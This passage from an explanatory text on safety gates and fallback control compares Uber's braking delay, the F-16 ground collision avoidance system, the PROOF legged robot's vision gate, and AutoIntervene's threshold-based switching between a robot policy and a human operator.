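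When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its newer software, the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough that the car would not have needed emergency braking. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the software had changed in too many ways to tell how much each change contributed.

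### Waiting until the last safe moment

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system also delays its interventions to avoid false alarms. The system, in service on F-16 fighters since 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third.

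Collision avoidance comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground deliberately. A system that interrupted them whenever the ground was close would get in their way and could itself cause an accident. Pilots would also be tempted to switch it off, which would leave them with no protection.

The system therefore waits until recovery is urgent but still possible. In the leaning-robot example, it would act just before 5 degrees. Uber's pause lasted one second regardless of how much time remained, so it could continue until braking was too late to help. The Air Force's approach is easier to apply to terrain, which is fixed and mapped, than to a pedestrian, whose path the software has to predict.

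The system has recovered aircraft whose pilots had lost consciousness, and the Air Force credits it with saving several lives. Not intervening is more dangerous when a pilot is unconscious than when a pilot is distracted. Yet a system that almost never interferes with a competent pilot can still protect an incapacitated one, provided it can reliably predict the collision and has a recovery manoeuvre that the aircraft can complete in time.

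### A fallback that has to work on its own

Closing a gate sometimes removes information that the base policy relies on. A legged robot that uses a camera to place its feet may fall if the camera fails, even if the gate detects the failure immediately. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a four-legged robot to handle this. The robot normally uses a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, but when the images become unreliable, it relies on its joint positions and sense of balance instead.

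The researchers first trained a simulated robot with an exact map of the ground. On ordinary terrain, they hid the map in 40% of episodes, so the robot had to learn to walk without it. A second network then learned to copy this behaviour using camera images. The researchers corrupted some of these images by blocking the view, adding noise or inserting false rectangles, and trained a gate to recognise the corruption.

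The gate either passes the visual information in full or replaces it with zeros. Giving it partial weight would be risky because the robot never trained with partly suppressed information.

The team tested three versions in simulation with strong corruption. The table shows how often the robot crossed each type of terrain in 100 attempts.

| Terrain | No training without the map | Fallback training, no gate | Full system |
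|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Upstairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Downstairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from training the robot to walk without vision. The version in the middle column also lacked the uncertainty estimate, so the remaining improvement may not come from the gate alone.

The gate missed 3.1% of inputs with the kinds of corruption used in training, and 24.0% of inputs with new kinds, such as stripes and oval reflections. It wrongly rejected only 0.3% to 0.4% of clean inputs. Its scores still separated inputs with new corruptions from clean ones well, with an AUROC of 0.995, so the 0.5 threshold used to measure these errors was poorly placed for the new corruptions. A stricter threshold might have caught many more of them without rejecting many clean inputs, but the designers would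 have needed examples of the new corruptions to choose it.

Uncertainty alone would have been a poor reason to reject the images. Even with a working camera, the robot's uncertainty rose sharply when it jumped over a gap, because the edge moved out of view. A rule that ignored vision whenever uncertainty was high could have discarded useful information mid-jump. The trained gate combines the uncertainty estimate with other signals, and it wrongly rejected 0.4% of inputs on clean obstacle courses. At 50 decisions per second, that is still about one wrong rejection every five seconds on average.

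The team also tested the real robot on flat ground and stairs with six kinds of visual disturbance. It failed in seven of 180 trials, and five of the failures involved motion blur on stairs. The gate may be less likely to flag a blurred image as unreliable because the image still resembles the terrain, but Wang and colleagues do not report the gate's decisions in these trials.

The fallback, walking by feel, works on slopes and stairs because the robot can react to each contact with the ground. But the robot cannot measure the far side of a gap by feel, so the corruption tests left out the jumps and high platforms. Anyone who sends the robot across a gap still needs a plan in case the camera fails just before take-off.

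### Rapid switching

A gate that can open and close repeatedly can also switch control too often. Suppose a person takes over whenever a robot's trust score falls below 0.5 and hands back control whenever it rises above 0.5. With scores of 0.49, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53, control switches at every reading. The person has no time to correct anything, and as the example of two stable controllers showed, rapid switching can make a system unstable even when each controller works well alone.

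One remedy is *hysteresis*, using one threshold to start an intervention and another to end it. The legged robot stops using its camera when the gate's score falls below 0.5 and starts again only when it reaches 0.8. With these thresholds, the person in the example would take over at 0.49 and keep control throughout.

Another remedy is to require *persistence*, so that control changes only after several readings in a row support it. If 5% of readings are false alarms and they occur independently, two in a row occur only 0.25% of the time. But successive false alarms usually share a cause, such as glare on the lens, so the real improvement is smaller. Persistence also delays the response. Uber's pause was in effect a persistence requirement, since the software responded only if the hazard lasted a full second.

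*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) combines both remedies in a system that passes control between a learned policy and a human operator. The policy moves two robot arms, planning 100 actions at a time. The system compares the camera images and the first 40 planned actions with recordings of successful attempts. It treats the plan as reliable if the recordings include similar scenes and the planned actions resemble those taken in them.

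While the policy is acting, the system searches only the part of each recording near the current stage of the task. This prevents it from approving an action that would suit a similar-looking scene at another stage. While the operator is acting, it searches the complete recordings, because the operator may have moved the task forward or back.

The two searches produce different ranges of scores, so Tang and Zhi calibrate separate thresholds on six held-out demonstrations per task. The operator takes over when either the visual match or the action match is in the worst 5% of its calibration scores. The policy regains control when both are outside the worst 30%. Each change requires two consecutive readings. The system takes five readings per second while the policy is in control and 30 while the operator is, so waiting for a second reading causes little delay.

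The switching was tested on a task in which the robot opens a box. In ten trials, the box was moved by 5 centimetres so that the robot would miss the lid, and in ten others it was left in place. The system was compared with adapted versions of two earlier ones, LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger. RND-DAgger switches according to how unfamiliar the situation looks, and it was tested with two persistence requirements for returning control.

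| System | Needed takeovers made | Takeovers that were needed | Needed returns made | Undisturbed trials with a false takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, short persistence | 80% | 16% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, long persistence | 80% | 16% | 75% | 90% |

RND-DAgger uses the same threshold to hand control to the operator and to return it to the policy. After control returned to the policy, a small rise in the score could immediately send it back to the operator. Requiring the score to stay below the threshold for longer delayed the return to the policy but did not stop these reversals. LazyDAgger kept the operator in control because the policy's planned actions still differed from the operator's.

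With no false takeovers in ten trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Tang and Zhi set up the earlier systems themselves using published procedures, and they tested only one policy on one task. The comparison supports using separate thresholds, but the systems also measure trust differently, so the thresholds may not explain the whole difference.

Another test showed that a robot can get stuck even when the scene looks familiar. Tang and Zhi lowered an object slightly, so the robot kept missing it although the camera images hardly changed. When the system tracked how far the task should have progressed, it called the operator in every trial. Without this tracking, it called the operator in only 30% of trials, and the robot could keep repeating the failed grasp.

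The team used the operator's corrections to retrain the policy on seven tasks. After two rounds, the policy's average success rate without help had risen from 31% to 80%, compared with 69% when operators decided when to take over. Automatic switching also took less of the operator's time, an average of 123 seconds per task instead of 180.

These operators were in a much better position to help than the one in Tempe. Each held a pair of control arms that moved in step with the robot's arms while the policy was acting, so when the operator took over, their hands were already in place to begin the correction.
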